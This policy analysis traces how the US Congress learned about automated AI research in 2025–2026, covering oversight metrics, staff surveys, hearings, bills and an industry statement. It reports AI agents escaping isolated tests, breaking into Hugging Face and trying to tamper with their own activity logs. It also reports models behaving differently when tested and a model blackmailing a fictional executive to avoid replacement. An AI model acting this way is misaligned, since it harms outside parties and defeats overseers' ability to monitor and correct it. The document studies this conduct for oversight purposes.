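Most of this work measures how capable AI is or how fast it is improving. A legislator might also want to know whether a lab's staff still understand and control the research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between how much human oversight AI research needs and how much people carry out. The paper distinguishes both amounts from oversight capacity, meaning the expertise, staff time and tools available. A lab may have plenty of capacity and leave it unused because checking costs money and slows the work.

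Automation could make AI research easier or harder to oversee. Agents leave detailed logs, and a company can watch them continuously, which human employees would not accept. If agents take over routine work, researchers also have more time to check the results. But agents can produce far more code and experiments than people can review, and researchers who no longer do the work themselves may lose the knowledge they need to spot mistakes.

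Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics, in four groups, to track automation, AI progress and oversight. The last column of the table shows how sensitive they think each kind of information would be for a company.

| Group | Metric | Who could collect or estimate it | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 1. AI performance on research tasks | Companies, outside testers | Low |
| | 2. AI compared with people and mixed teams | Companies, outside testers | Low to moderate |
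| | 3. How often oversight systems catch an AI told to sabotage research | Companies | Low to moderate |
| | 4. Tests for misaligned behaviour | Companies, outside testers | Low to moderate |
| | 5. Yearly fall in the computing power needed for a given performance | Companies, outside researchers | Low to moderate |
| Surveys | 6. Staff views on AI use and productivity | Companies, with surveys that outsiders design | Low |
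| | 7. AI's role in high-stakes decisions | Companies, reporting to government in confidence | High |
| Operations | 8. How researchers spend their time | Companies, with software that outsiders build | Low to moderate |
| | 9. Defects in AI-generated work, by level of review | Companies | Moderate to high |
| | 10. Incidents in which AI tried to subvert research | Companies, reporting to government in confidence | Moderate to high |
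| Organisation | 11. Number, seniority and performance of researchers | Companies, outsiders using public sources | Moderate to high |
| | 12. How a company divides its computing power | Companies, reporting to government in confidence; outsiders using public sources | High |
| | 13. Computing costs as a share of research spending | Companies, reporting to government in confidence | Moderate |
| | 14. What AI may do without human approval | Companies | Moderate to high |

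Outside researchers can do the most with capability tests, which are also the least sensitive. Companies have to supply the figures on what happens when their staff rely on AI in real work, such as its role in major decisions and the defects that get past review. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could receive some of the sensitive figures in confidence, perhaps as industry-wide totals.

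They also stress that the metrics work best in combination, such as AI's role in high-stakes decisions (metric 7) with defects in AI-generated work (metric 9). To illustrate why with invented numbers, suppose a lab makes 500 high-stakes decisions a year, such as whether to launch a large training run. Staff adopt an AI recommendation largely unchanged in 10% of them, and 2% of AI recommendations contain a serious defect. About one decision a year would then be based on a seriously defective recommendation (500 × 0.10 × 0.02 = 1).

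A year later, the share of decisions has risen to 40%. If the defect rate has fallen to 0.5%, the lab still makes about one bad decision of this kind a year, so the extra reliance on AI has done no harm. If the defect rate has risen to 4%, the lab makes eight. A legislator who knew only the share of decisions could not tell these cases apart, and knowing only the defect rate would not show whether the errors affected major decisions or just minor experiments.

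The metrics have weaknesses. A company that feared regulation could understate its use of AI, and outsiders would struggle to detect this. Most of the metrics also measure automation that has already happened. One task that still needs people, such as setting the direction of research, could hold back progress after AI has taken over nearly everything else. If AI then learned to do that task, progress could jump while the metrics barely changed.

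Companies would also need to count things the same way. Epoch AI has made a start by listing over sixty tasks in AI research and rating each from 0 to 5 for how far AI automates it. OpenAI used a framework from Epoch AI to classify its agents' work, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

### The Hugging Face incident

In a July 2026 failure of oversight at OpenAI, roughly 1,200 agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were supposed to be taking cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another. They sought private information and tried to tamper with transcripts of their own activity, as Chan and colleagues recount in their paper on the intelligence explosion.

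In August, METR and Redwood Research published a brief independent investigation by Ryan Greenblatt, Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk into how the agents behaved, reasoned and collaborated. Chan and colleagues cite it for the number of agents and their supposed isolation, and cite it alongside OpenAI's own accounts for the break-in and the attempted tampering. Outsiders were therefore able to reconstruct a good deal after the event. But such investigations depend on records of what the agents did, and these agents had tried to alter theirs. In October METR argued that labs should treat the tools they use to observe agents as critical to security, because AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

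Investigators cannot tell from one case how often such breaches happen, because they would also need to know how many similar tests went as planned and how many breaches went unnoticed. The agents were also taking a test of hacking skills, so agents doing ordinary research may behave differently. Still, the case shows that a large group of agents at a leading lab could get out of a test and harm another company. Chan and colleagues also cite reports of other incidents in 2026. Anthropic reported three real-world incidents in its own cybersecurity evaluations, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported unsanctioned behaviour by agents during its cyber tests.

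METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the Senate written testimony about the incident in September. An incident like this would probably count under metric 10. For each such incident, a company would record when it happened, how staff detected it, how much damage it did, and whether the agents were pursuing a goal or had misunderstood their instructions. With these records from several labs, a legislature could begin to see whether incidents were becoming more common.

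### Obstacles to outside testing

Labs use their newest models internally before releasing them, so outsiders who test public models are usually studying an earlier stage of automation. METR's work at Anthropic covered three unreleased models whose training ended between July and October, according to The Indian Express. Outsiders could test those models only by invitation at the time.

Access also depends on the company's consent. Four companies took part in the Frontier risk report, and METR had no power to make any others join. A company that cooperates can set terms on what becomes public, as Anthropic did. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, concludes that labs are best placed to track how far AI automates their research, and that outsiders working from indirect signals would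 be far less reliable. It also predicts that labs will be reluctant to share this data voluntarily, for fear of competitors, regulators and damage to their reputation.

Even with full access, testers may not see how a model normally behaves. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan and colleagues warn that frontier models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and adjust their behaviour. A model may therefore behave better in a test than it otherwise would, which makes a good result weaker evidence that the model is safe.

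It matters less if a model detects a test of ability, provided it performs as well as it can. Kirgis and colleagues told their agents about the evaluation, partly because hiding it from capable models is becoming impractical and partly to explain exactly what they wanted. Researchers cannot do this when they test honesty or obedience. They could instead study records of a model's ordinary work, which contain no staged test to detect, but those records belong to the labs.

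## Surveys and public statements: what legislators and their staff knew

Better disclosures and tests help legislative oversight only if legislators pay attention to them. A senator may have heard that AI could be dangerous without knowing that labs use AI to build new AI systems, or may understand automated AI research well but spend their time on other legislation. Several people have tried to measure what Congress knows and wants, but most of their results concern AI in general, and nobody appears to have tested whether members understand automated AI research.

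### What members have said in public

On January 16, 2026, a user called zroe1 on the forum LessWrong posted *What Washington Says About AGI*, which tried to cover every member of Congress. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched the web for each member's public statements on AI. OpenAI's GPT-4o then scored the members on how much they worried about human extinction, how much they focused on competition with China, and how seriously they took artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at about the human level in every area.

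By this measure, roughly 20 members took AGI seriously, or about 4% of Congress. Claude found no substantial statements on AI from 151 members, more than a quarter. zroe1 judged that five of the members who took AGI seriously cared only about losing a race to China, not about safety. The two parties took AGI about equally seriously, though most of the members who worried most about extinction were Democrats. Three of the members with the strongest records on AI safety have some technical training. Bill Foster used neural networks as a physicist in the 1990s, Ted Lieu has a computer science degree, and Don Beyer is studying for a master's in machine learning.

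Very little of this concerns automated AI research. The post quotes nearly every member on the list, but only the quotation from Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, mentions the subject. He calls for investment in ways to oversee automated AI research and development. At a House hearing on competition with China, Moran also asked about the strategic surprises automated research might bring, as Mowshowitz noted in *Congress Asks Better Questions*. Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, compared humanity's position to that of the Neanderthals. This is a grave warning, but someone could give it without knowing anything about how labs do their research.

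A web search can miss a local radio interview or a remark deep in a hearing transcript, so some of the 151 may well have said something. Other members made the list on thin evidence. Dan Crenshaw's entry rests on a 2023 podcast with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known writer on AI risk, and Jill Tokuda's rests on very few statements.

The scoring also adds noise. GPT-4o may split its probability between two scores, so zroe1 weighted the possible scores by their probability and averaged them. If the model gives a 70% chance to a score of 90 and a 30% chance to a score of 30, the member gets 72, which hides the model's uncertainty. Zroe1 acknowledged the noise but thought there was far more signal. They checked the quotations in the post and some of the scores, and agreed with a reader that a separate verification pass would have been useful.

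Even a complete and accurate list of public statements would be an imperfect guide to what members know. One reader who works in policy warned that a politician can express concern about a problem and then vote against every bill that addresses it. The list could also miss members who learn a good deal in private briefings and never mention it.

Members also don't write everything they say. Lawmakers and aides now use chatbots to draft speeches and news releases and to prepare questions for hearings, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026). Decker's *Who Uses AI in Congress?* analysed the whole Congressional Record, the official account of proceedings, for signs of AI-written text, and found that staff moving between offices explained much of its spread. A sharp question about AI research may therefore reflect what an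 aide knows or what a chatbot suggested. Some of the text that GPT-4o scored may also have been written by a chatbot.

The list was also soon out of date, because it predates the Hugging Face incident and the response in Congress to a researcher's resignation that autumn. Pat Harrigan, who is not on the list, later spoke of AI "building the next generation of AI itself" in a press release from Rep. Whitesides's office about a bill to monitor that kind of work.

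### Surveys of congressional staff

Aides are easier to survey than members, and they prepare many of the questions and bills. Punchbowl News, working with the public affairs firm LSG, regularly polls senior aides and publishes results in *The Canvass Capitol Hill*. Another survey series, CNCT Capitol Pulse, reaches the public partly through HillFaith's *HILL STAFF VIEWS*. The consultancy Penta Group surveyed a wider set of officials and shared its results with Axios' *AI+ Government*.

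| Survey | Date | Respondents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punchbowl News | Undated, probably 2023 or 2024 | Senior aides, no number given | 13% thought Congress likely to pass AI regulation that year; 63% said their member thought it important to prioritise legislation on AI risks |
| Punchbowl News | November 2025 | 85 senior aides | 25% thought Congress likely to pass a law on preempting (overriding) state AI rules in 2026 |
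| Punchbowl News | April 2026 | Senior aides, no number given | 11% thought this Congress likely to pass a federal AI framework |
| HillFaith (Capitol Pulse) | Reported by February 2026 | Aides, no number given | 57% wanted a mix of federal and state AI rules, 37% federal rules only, 3% state rules only |
| HillFaith (Capitol Pulse) | Undated | Aides, no number given | 86% wanted government rather than private industry to be the first regulator of AI |
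| Axios (Penta Group) | 2026 | 2,060 senior staff in Congress, the administration and agencies | 27% said AI informs their view of a topic, up from 17% in 2025 |

The April figure of 11% for an AI framework was low compared with 48% for the farm bill and 43% for online protections for children. Republicans were more hopeful about an AI framework than Democrats, at 18% against 5%. Punchbowl News collected the answers between April 6 and 24. If about 85 aides took part, as in November, the 11% would be nine people and the 5% of Democrats would be two. Even with a random sample of that size, the 11% would have a margin of error of about seven points either way, and this sample was not random because the aides had signed up to take part.

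Of the 85 aides in the November survey, 37% were chiefs of staff, 23% were communications directors and only 11% were legislative directors. People in these jobs are well placed to judge which bills will pass, but they have no particular reason to know how a lab trains its models.

Members may think a subject important even when their aides expect a bill on it to fail. In the undated Punchbowl survey, 63% of aides said their member thought legislation on AI risks was important, nearly five times the share who expected Congress to pass any that year. Aides may expect a bill to fail because the parties disagree about state laws, or because too few working weeks remain. But aides risk nothing by calling a subject important on their member's behalf, and the question did not make them choose between AI and other subjects, so the 63% is weak evidence of how much priority members give AI.

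The Capitol Pulse results are about who should write the rules. Support for a mix of federal and state rules was almost identical among Republican aides (57.5%) and Democratic aides (57%), which is striking because the White House wanted to block state laws at the time. But both HillFaith and the Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) describe the winning option as a "reasonable" combination. If that word was in the question, it probably attracted some votes. The institute presents the result as a glimpse of the views of 12,000 aides, but without a sample size it is impossible to know how well the result represents them.

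The 86% result also doesn't fit HillFaith's breakdown by age, which shows 88% support among aides over 30 and 94% among younger ones. The overall figure should fall between those two, unless many respondents gave no age. Penta Group's survey had by far the largest sample, but it was about using AI, and an aide who asks a chatbot to explain a tax bill may know nothing about AI research.

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) surveyed 524 elected county, municipal and township officials in spring 2022 and another 504 a year later, so it could compare opinion before and after the release of ChatGPT. Nobody appears to have published a similar survey of members of Congress.

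### A survey of national security practitioners

More detailed evidence comes from people who advise or work in government, few of them in Congress. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 national security practitioners and policymakers for *AI and the Future of National Security*, a paper for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank. About 87% had worked for the US government. Of those, 17%, or roughly 16 people, had been members of Congress, congressional aides or employees of a congressional support agency.

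The median respondent expected AGI by 2032 and superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond humans in every domain, by 2038, though 20 people said superintelligence would never happen. The median respondent put the chance of AI operating outside human control within ten years at 33%, but answers varied widely, with the middle half ranging from 15% to 75%. Respondents split evenly, 39% to 39%, on whether reliable warning signs would come before AGI.

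These people had clearly heard of AI risk, and many took it very seriously. Their views on automated AI research are less clear. A gap of only a few years between AGI and superintelligence would fit with AI speeding up its own development, but the timeline questions did not cover how respondents expected superintelligence to come about.

The Future of Life Institute, which funded the survey, has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. The way IST recruited respondents is a bigger concern than the funder's position. IST sent 350 invitations through professional networks and referrals and offered $150 for a completed survey. As Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge, people who already consider AI important may have been more likely to take part. About 85% of respondents dealt with AI risks and opportunities in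 their jobs, which is certainly a higher share than in Congress as a whole.

Some of IST's own summaries go further than its data. According to the foreword, a majority of respondents put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they find acceptable. That majority is 61% of the 56 people who gave usable answers to both questions, or 34 of the 111 respondents. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) reports that Tkeshelashvili said at the launch event that respondents were "very confident" AI would escape human control within ten years, but their median estimate of that probability was only 33%.

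In written answers, respondents agreed almost unanimously that the national security community underestimates the pace of AI. "We are fighting the war of 2023 still," one wrote. The question asked for the biggest gap in the community's understanding, so some criticism was inevitable, but respondents could have named other gaps, and several did say that officials overestimate AI in some areas. IST stopped collecting answers on July 15, just before the Hugging Face incident became public, so the incident did not influence these views.

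### Words and witnesses

Survey results depend on who agrees to answer, which is one reason to look at the legislative record instead. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) searched the Congressional Record for "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning". It counted each event once, however often the terms came up, and left out abbreviations. The count would therefore have missed a speech that used only "AI" but included the reading of a bill that contained the full term.

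Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2025* (2025) gives a similar count for the legislatures of 75 countries, where mentions of AI rose from 1,557 in 2023 to 1,889 in 2024. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 5 witnesses at congressional hearings on AI in 2017, 18 in 2022, 131 in 2023 and 102 in 2025. The jump in 2023 came right after the release of ChatGPT, so committees can evidently react within months when a technology is in the news. Industry's share of witnesses rose from 13% in the Congress of 2017–18 to 37% in the current one, while the share from universities fell from 26% to 15% and the share from government from 35% to 10%.

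Stanford HAI sorts the witnesses into twelve subject areas, and automated AI research is not one of them. General AI governance had the most witnesses (113), followed by national security and defence (74). Witnesses at hearings on automated research could be counted under either of these, or under "R&D and innovation".

General counts like these can rise without anyone in Congress mentioning automated research. According to an article on Rep. Min's website, one member at a House roundtable on AI in April 2026 asked about AI-generated pornography that uses real people's likenesses, another worried that a military AI might refuse to allow lethal action, and a third raised energy use. These are all reasonable questions, but such a count would not distinguish them from a question about AI systems that build other AI systems.

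Nobody appears to have published a count of how often "automated AI research", "recursive self-improvement" or related terms come up in congressional hearings or the Congressional Record. The Record is searchable online back to 1995, so a basic count would take little work. But it would miss many mentions of the idea, because members tend to describe it in their own words. Harrigan's remark about AI building the next generation of AI, for example, contains neither term.

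## Letters, hearings and bills in Congress up to August 2026

Letters, transcripts and press releases show roughly when members of Congress took up automated AI research. Senators made their first large effort to learn about AI in 2023, and the roadmap they wrote afterward does not mention the subject. Two years later one member asked about it at a hearing, and in August 2026 two representatives introduced a bill on it.

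### Briefings and forums, 2023 and 2024

In the summer of 2023 a bipartisan group of senators led by Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, organised three briefings on AI for their colleagues. The third was the first classified briefing for all senators solely on AI. That autumn the group held nine "Insight Forums", where senators moderated discussions between invited experts. More than 150 experts took part, according to the roadmap that the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group published in May 2024. The senators chose this format partly because no single committee is responsible for AI.

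Several guests later warned publicly about automated AI research. Jack Clark of Anthropic attended the first forum. His colleague Jared Kaplan attended the eighth, on AI risks, along with Yoshua Bengio and the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that had worried about self-improving AI for years. The senators summarised that forum in one paragraph, reporting that participants disagreed widely about catastrophic risks and mostly agreed that more research was needed.

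The roadmap contains nothing about AI that improves AI. The senators wrote about AI research and development only as work the government should fund, and they wanted at least $32 billion a year for it outside defence. They came closest to the subject in a passage on AGI, where they asked committees to define the term, estimate how likely AGI was and assess the size of its risks. They also asked committees to decide when a model should need testing before deployment, but did not discuss what labs do with a model before they deploy it.

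Experts may still have raised the subject. Many participants also submitted written statements, which could contain points that the summaries leave out. But if an expert did raise it at a forum, the senators did not pass it on in their roadmap to the committees that write bills. In the House, a task force chaired by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a graduate degree in AI, published its own report in December 2024. Finding the first mention of automated AI research in an official document would require searching that report and the written statements too.

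Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* later concluded that working groups and new committees had failed to advance bills beyond basic proposals and road maps. The senators had a more modest aim, to help their colleagues understand the choices.

### The China committee hearing of June 2025

The first detailed exchange on automated AI research took place on June 25, 2025, at a public hearing about competition with China held by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians*, 2025). The witnesses were Clark, the defence analyst Thomas Mahnken, and Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who handles government affairs for the AI Policy Network.

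Beall raised the subject of superintelligence, telling the committee that the United States was in two races, one with China for commercial and military advantage and one toward superintelligence. He described the second as "humanity against time" because people might lose control of such systems whoever built them. He asked Congress to set up a classified programme to test for this risk. He also wanted a narrow dialogue with China if uncontrollable systems appeared to be close.

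Some members already had similar worries. Before any witness spoke, Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the committee's senior Democrat, played a clip from *The Matrix*, compared its rogue machines to AGI, and said he was working on an AGI safety bill.

Fourteen members asked questions, and two used the word "superintelligence". One, Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, expected the first country to build it to become the superpower of the century, and called for the urgency of the Manhattan Project. The other, Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, cited Beall's testimony and asked whether China, Russia or even the United States might lose control of its own systems. Her time ran out, so she asked for written answers. Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, suspected that the testimony had "scared the hell out of" many members, and asked whether too much attention to safety would slow the country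 down. Clark thought not, and compared safety research to the seat belts and airbags that help sell cars, but Mahnken answered "Absolutely."

Only Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican who spoke second to last, asked about automated AI research. He said his understanding was that AI systems would soon be able to do their own research and development, sometimes in ways people could not control. None of the witnesses had mentioned this in their spoken testimony, so he must have learned about it elsewhere. He asked how the United States could make the best use of automated AI research while keeping China from gaining the same ability.

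Clark wanted intelligence agencies to find out whether Chinese systems could do AI research, and the government to work with American companies to study the risks. He had already told the committee about an experiment in which Claude tried to blackmail a fictional executive who planned to replace it, and he now said that nobody would want a system that occasionally does this to design its own successor.

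Moran also asked what "red line" America could not let China cross. Beall replied that the danger starts when a system at the level of AGI can build its own successors, and that the government needed to be testing for this. Moran agreed "absolutely", then went back to the need to win the race. Although Moran had asked about China, Beall's answer would apply equally to American labs.

Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*, written the same week, judged that the members showed an awareness that "would have been unthinkable just months ago". That is fair to several of them, but only one of the fourteen questioners raised automated research, which is weak evidence for any claim about awareness of that subject. Transformer also noted that Congress seemed ready at the time to block state regulation of AI for ten years.

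The hearing did not lead quickly to new rules either. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, asked whether outside checks should be mandatory for some high-risk uses of AI. Clark said it was too early, because government and industry first had to agree on the tests, ideally within a year. His advice may have been sound, but his own company would have been subject to the checks.

### Spring 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic limited its Mythos model to selected customers because the model was so good at breaking into computer systems. Soon afterward, a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable on AI, which is less formal than a hearing. According to AP, Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked the panel whether the country "might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, did not think AI would kill everyone, but he urged the government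 to spend heavily on safety research. Maxwell Frost of Florida, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said he had no faith that Congress would adopt sensible rules in time.

Beall was also on this panel. AP reports that he warned about losing America's competitive edge, and its story includes no exchange about AI doing AI research. The subject may still have come up, since a short news story leaves out most of what people say in such a meeting. But the fears AP describes are about what AI might do to the world, and a model's skill at hacking prompted them.

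A letter from Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, is much closer to the subject. He wrote to five senior officials: the secretaries of the Treasury, Commerce and State, and the president's advisers on cybersecurity and science. *Senator Banks calls for strong AI oversight* (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, 2026), an announcement published on May 14, dates the letter to May 13, the week of President Trump's talks with China. Press reports have placed it in June.

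Banks wrote that AI systems might come to outperform people at making breakthroughs in AI, and called this "potentially the most meaningful threshold articulated thus far". He expected such systems to bring rapid, self-reinforcing improvements, and concluded that America must reach the threshold before China does. Beall had called nearly the same threshold a red line. A legislator can therefore understand the technical argument and take it as a reason to go faster.

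Banks did not ignore the risks. He doubted that people yet know how to keep powerful AI under control, and several of his questions concern work inside the labs:

- How can the government gain enough insight to assess models for automated AI research and for loss of control?
- What does it need to know before a company releases a model to anyone outside?
- Which incidents should companies report at once, such as an AI system trying to copy itself out of the lab?
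- What happens if a company decides to stop sharing information under a voluntary agreement?

The second question is about internal deployment, although Banks did not use the term. He asked for a staff briefing within 60 days, or by mid-July. He addressed his questions and the briefing request only to the administration, not to the labs. The officials had no duty to reply in public, and the letter itself cannot show what he learned.

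Also in May, 35 members of Congress signed a letter that named automated AI research as a capability to watch. The concern had evidently spread beyond one senator's office. But a signature is weaker evidence that a member understands the issue than a letter from the member's own office, because members often sign what a colleague's staff have written.

### Pacing the Frontier

On July 28, 2026, about a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, employees of competing labs published Pacing the Frontier (2026), a joint statement of about 150 words. The signers state that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then advance faster than people can understand or control it. They add that the world may need a way to buy time, but that no company or country wants to slow down alone and the tools for slowing down together do not exist.

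They therefore asked the US government to back work with other countries on the technology and the rules that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Pacing here means limiting the speed of automated AI research, which could be done in many ways.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains why the signers turned to the government. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by continuing, whatever the other does, even if both would prefer to stop together. An outside authority that can check on everyone changes those incentives.

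The statement had 1,134 signers on the first evening, 267 of whom kept their names off the public list, according to a copy made by akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier*. Anthropic employed 533 of the signers, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. The total had reached 1,324 by August 2, when *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) described the statement. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

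The signers were still a small minority of the workforce. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes an estimate based on LinkedIn staff numbers that about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed by the first evening, compared with 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google DeepMind. These figures do not measure disagreement, because people who had not signed within a day may not have seen the statement. The signers also included recruiters and sales staff, not just researchers. The seniority of the best-known signers is more informative than the total, because chief scientists know how far automation has gone in their own labs.

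Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement. Anthropic linked it to its own June report on AI that builds AI. OpenAI wrote that AI progress might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and that the company hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. OpenAI's proposal for federal law, *a blueprint for a federal framework*, similarly argues that democratic processes, rather than any single lab, should decide how fast AI advances.

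The industry was also making other requests of legislators at the same time. Willison describes a letter of July 24, organised by Microsoft, in which 235 companies defended open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. OpenAI later signed it too. The two positions are compatible in principle, but a limit on the pace of AI research would be harder to enforce if capable models were freely available around the world.

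The signers did not ask any company to slow down now (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they did not want a pause. They set no deadline, proposed no bill and did not ask for new duties to disclose information or admit inspectors. The Center for American Progress noted that they also left the mechanisms for pacing undefined.

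Mowshowitz considers this vagueness a strength because people could sign without believing it was time to slow down or sharing any particular view of the danger. Nate Soares of MIRI, whose criticism Mowshowitz reproduces, thinks the wording hides too much. The phrase "emerging risks" could refer to today's models escaping from tests or to future AI wiping out humanity. Soares suspected that many signers meant the second while most readers would assume the first. This ambiguity is a practical problem for legislators, because better security at the labs might deal with the first risk but do very little about the second.

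### How much evidence the statement offers

IFP objected that the signers gave no specific justification for their three main claims: that labs are close to fully automating AI research, that this would be dangerous, and that an option to pace it is a good response. IFP itself found some empirical support for the first claim, including an Anthropic experiment on an open problem in AI safety. Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers with a similar amount of time improved it by 23%. For the other two claims, IFP found mainly qualitative arguments, but it thought the risks were plausible enough to justify preparing.

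The objection is right that the statement contains no data, and a senator who read nothing else could not check it. But it is a little unfair to the signers, since a short petition is meant to show who agrees with a position, and the supporting arguments were available elsewhere. Tyler Johnston, who runs a group that monitors AI companies, told Nolan that agreement among such bitter rivals was itself a warning. The agreement is evidence that insiders are worried, because people do not usually ask a government to prepare limits on their own work, but it is weak evidence of how fast AI research is accelerating.

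Supporters of the same sentence about "pacing" can have very different policies in mind. IFP suggests setting thresholds for the most dangerous kinds of automated research and giving labs that cross one incentives to move chips and staff to safety work or useful applications. AI could still improve much faster under this policy than it does today. Micah Carroll, an OpenAI employee who signed, wrote that the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development.

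### From the statement to a bill

Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, backed the statement on August 4, a week after it appeared. *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026) describes the statement's request accurately, but his own argument was about AI models that had hacked real organisations. He used the occasion to call for "clear, mandatory rules of the road", which the signers had not requested. It is hard to tell whether the statement changed his mind.

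The link to the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act is more explicit. George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, introduced the bill in late August to have CAISI, the government's AI testing body, track how well AI systems can do AI research. Whitesides's office said the bill "responds directly to" Pacing the Frontier and mentioned its more than 1,300 signers.

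Even so, the announcement does not prove that the statement caused the bill. The sponsors also mention the July break-in, which no federal agency had foreseen, and they mention it before the statement. They may already have been working on the bill in July. They also had a good reason to cite a statement signed by chief executives, because it suggests that the industry would accept the bill. The signers had asked for an international effort, whereas the sponsors list only domestic measures, though monitoring could be a first step toward an international effort.

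Dates are more useful for ruling out explanations. On July 23, Moran and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to keep a way to shut down their most advanced systems (WLRN, 2026, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*). The Pacing the Frontier statement came out five days later, so it cannot have prompted that bill. The FRONTIER Act, a broader safety bill from Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, arrived on the same day. It grew out of a 269-page draft that they had released on June 4 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*), so the idea predates both the statement and the news of the break-in. The break-in may still have affected when members introduced these bills and how much attention the bills got.

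Beall recommended a narrow dialogue with China in June 2025. Eleven months later, Banks recommended talks on a "narrower range of AI issues" in a letter that does not mention Beall. Banks may have got the idea from Beall or from someone who had heard him. He may equally have come up with it himself, since he was writing in the week of the talks and wanted an alternative to the grand bargain that others had proposed.

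The public record also leaves out a good deal of contact between experts and members. At the 2025 hearing, Krishnamoorthi repeated a story Clark had told him in an earlier meeting. Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, greeted Clark as someone he already knew and quoted from his newsletter. When Moran asked about electricity supply, Clark offered to continue in private. Moran's understanding of automated AI research could have come from a conversation like these, from an aide or from his own reading. A researcher would need to interview the staff involved and see the drafts from before July 28 to find out which it was, and whether Whitesides and Harrigan would have introduced their bill without the statement.

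## A researcher's resignation and the response in Congress, September to December 2026

On September 8, 2026, ten days after Whitesides and Harrigan announced their bill, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned on X that Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". He wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His resignation set off a much larger reaction in Congress than the bill had. The next day, members were sending letters and announcing proposals, and on September 30 a Senate subcommittee heard testimony on automated AI research. By early December, Congress had passed no law on the subject.

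### Before the resignation

Members of Congress were already responding to the Hugging Face break-in. In August, Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, led dozens of lawmakers in demanding information from OpenAI and Anthropic about their models' escapes from testing. He later complained that the companies had not answered most of his questions, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Proposal Would Forbid 'AI Oligarchs From Building Machines'*.

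On September 3, Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont announced a bill to ban superintelligence. Sanders referred to the break-in when he announced it, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. On the same day, Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced a Stop Rogue AI Act. Around the same time, Lieu and Foster met Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, to discuss a select committee on AI, Hindustan Times reported. All of these came before Coxon's resignation, so it did not prompt them.

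### The first week

Coxon, who was 27, had spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and then Anthropic. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* that he gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving. He had been at the company for four months, and employees must stay for six before their stock vests.

Coxon revealed no secret documents or incidents. According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up*, he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. He feared that it would, because he expected a company under pressure to race to skip steps in overseeing its models. The lost shares suggest that he meant what he wrote, but they are not evidence that his forecast was right. Two current Anthropic researchers, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly agreed with him.

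The post went up on a Tuesday evening. On Wednesday, September 9:

- Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for information about the break-in.
- Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked the Senate's leaders to create a select committee on AI.
- Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, called for urgent talks with China on AI safety.
- Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, proposed a special session of Congress.
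- Khanna called for a new federal regulator.
- Sanders invited colleagues to a private briefing the following week.

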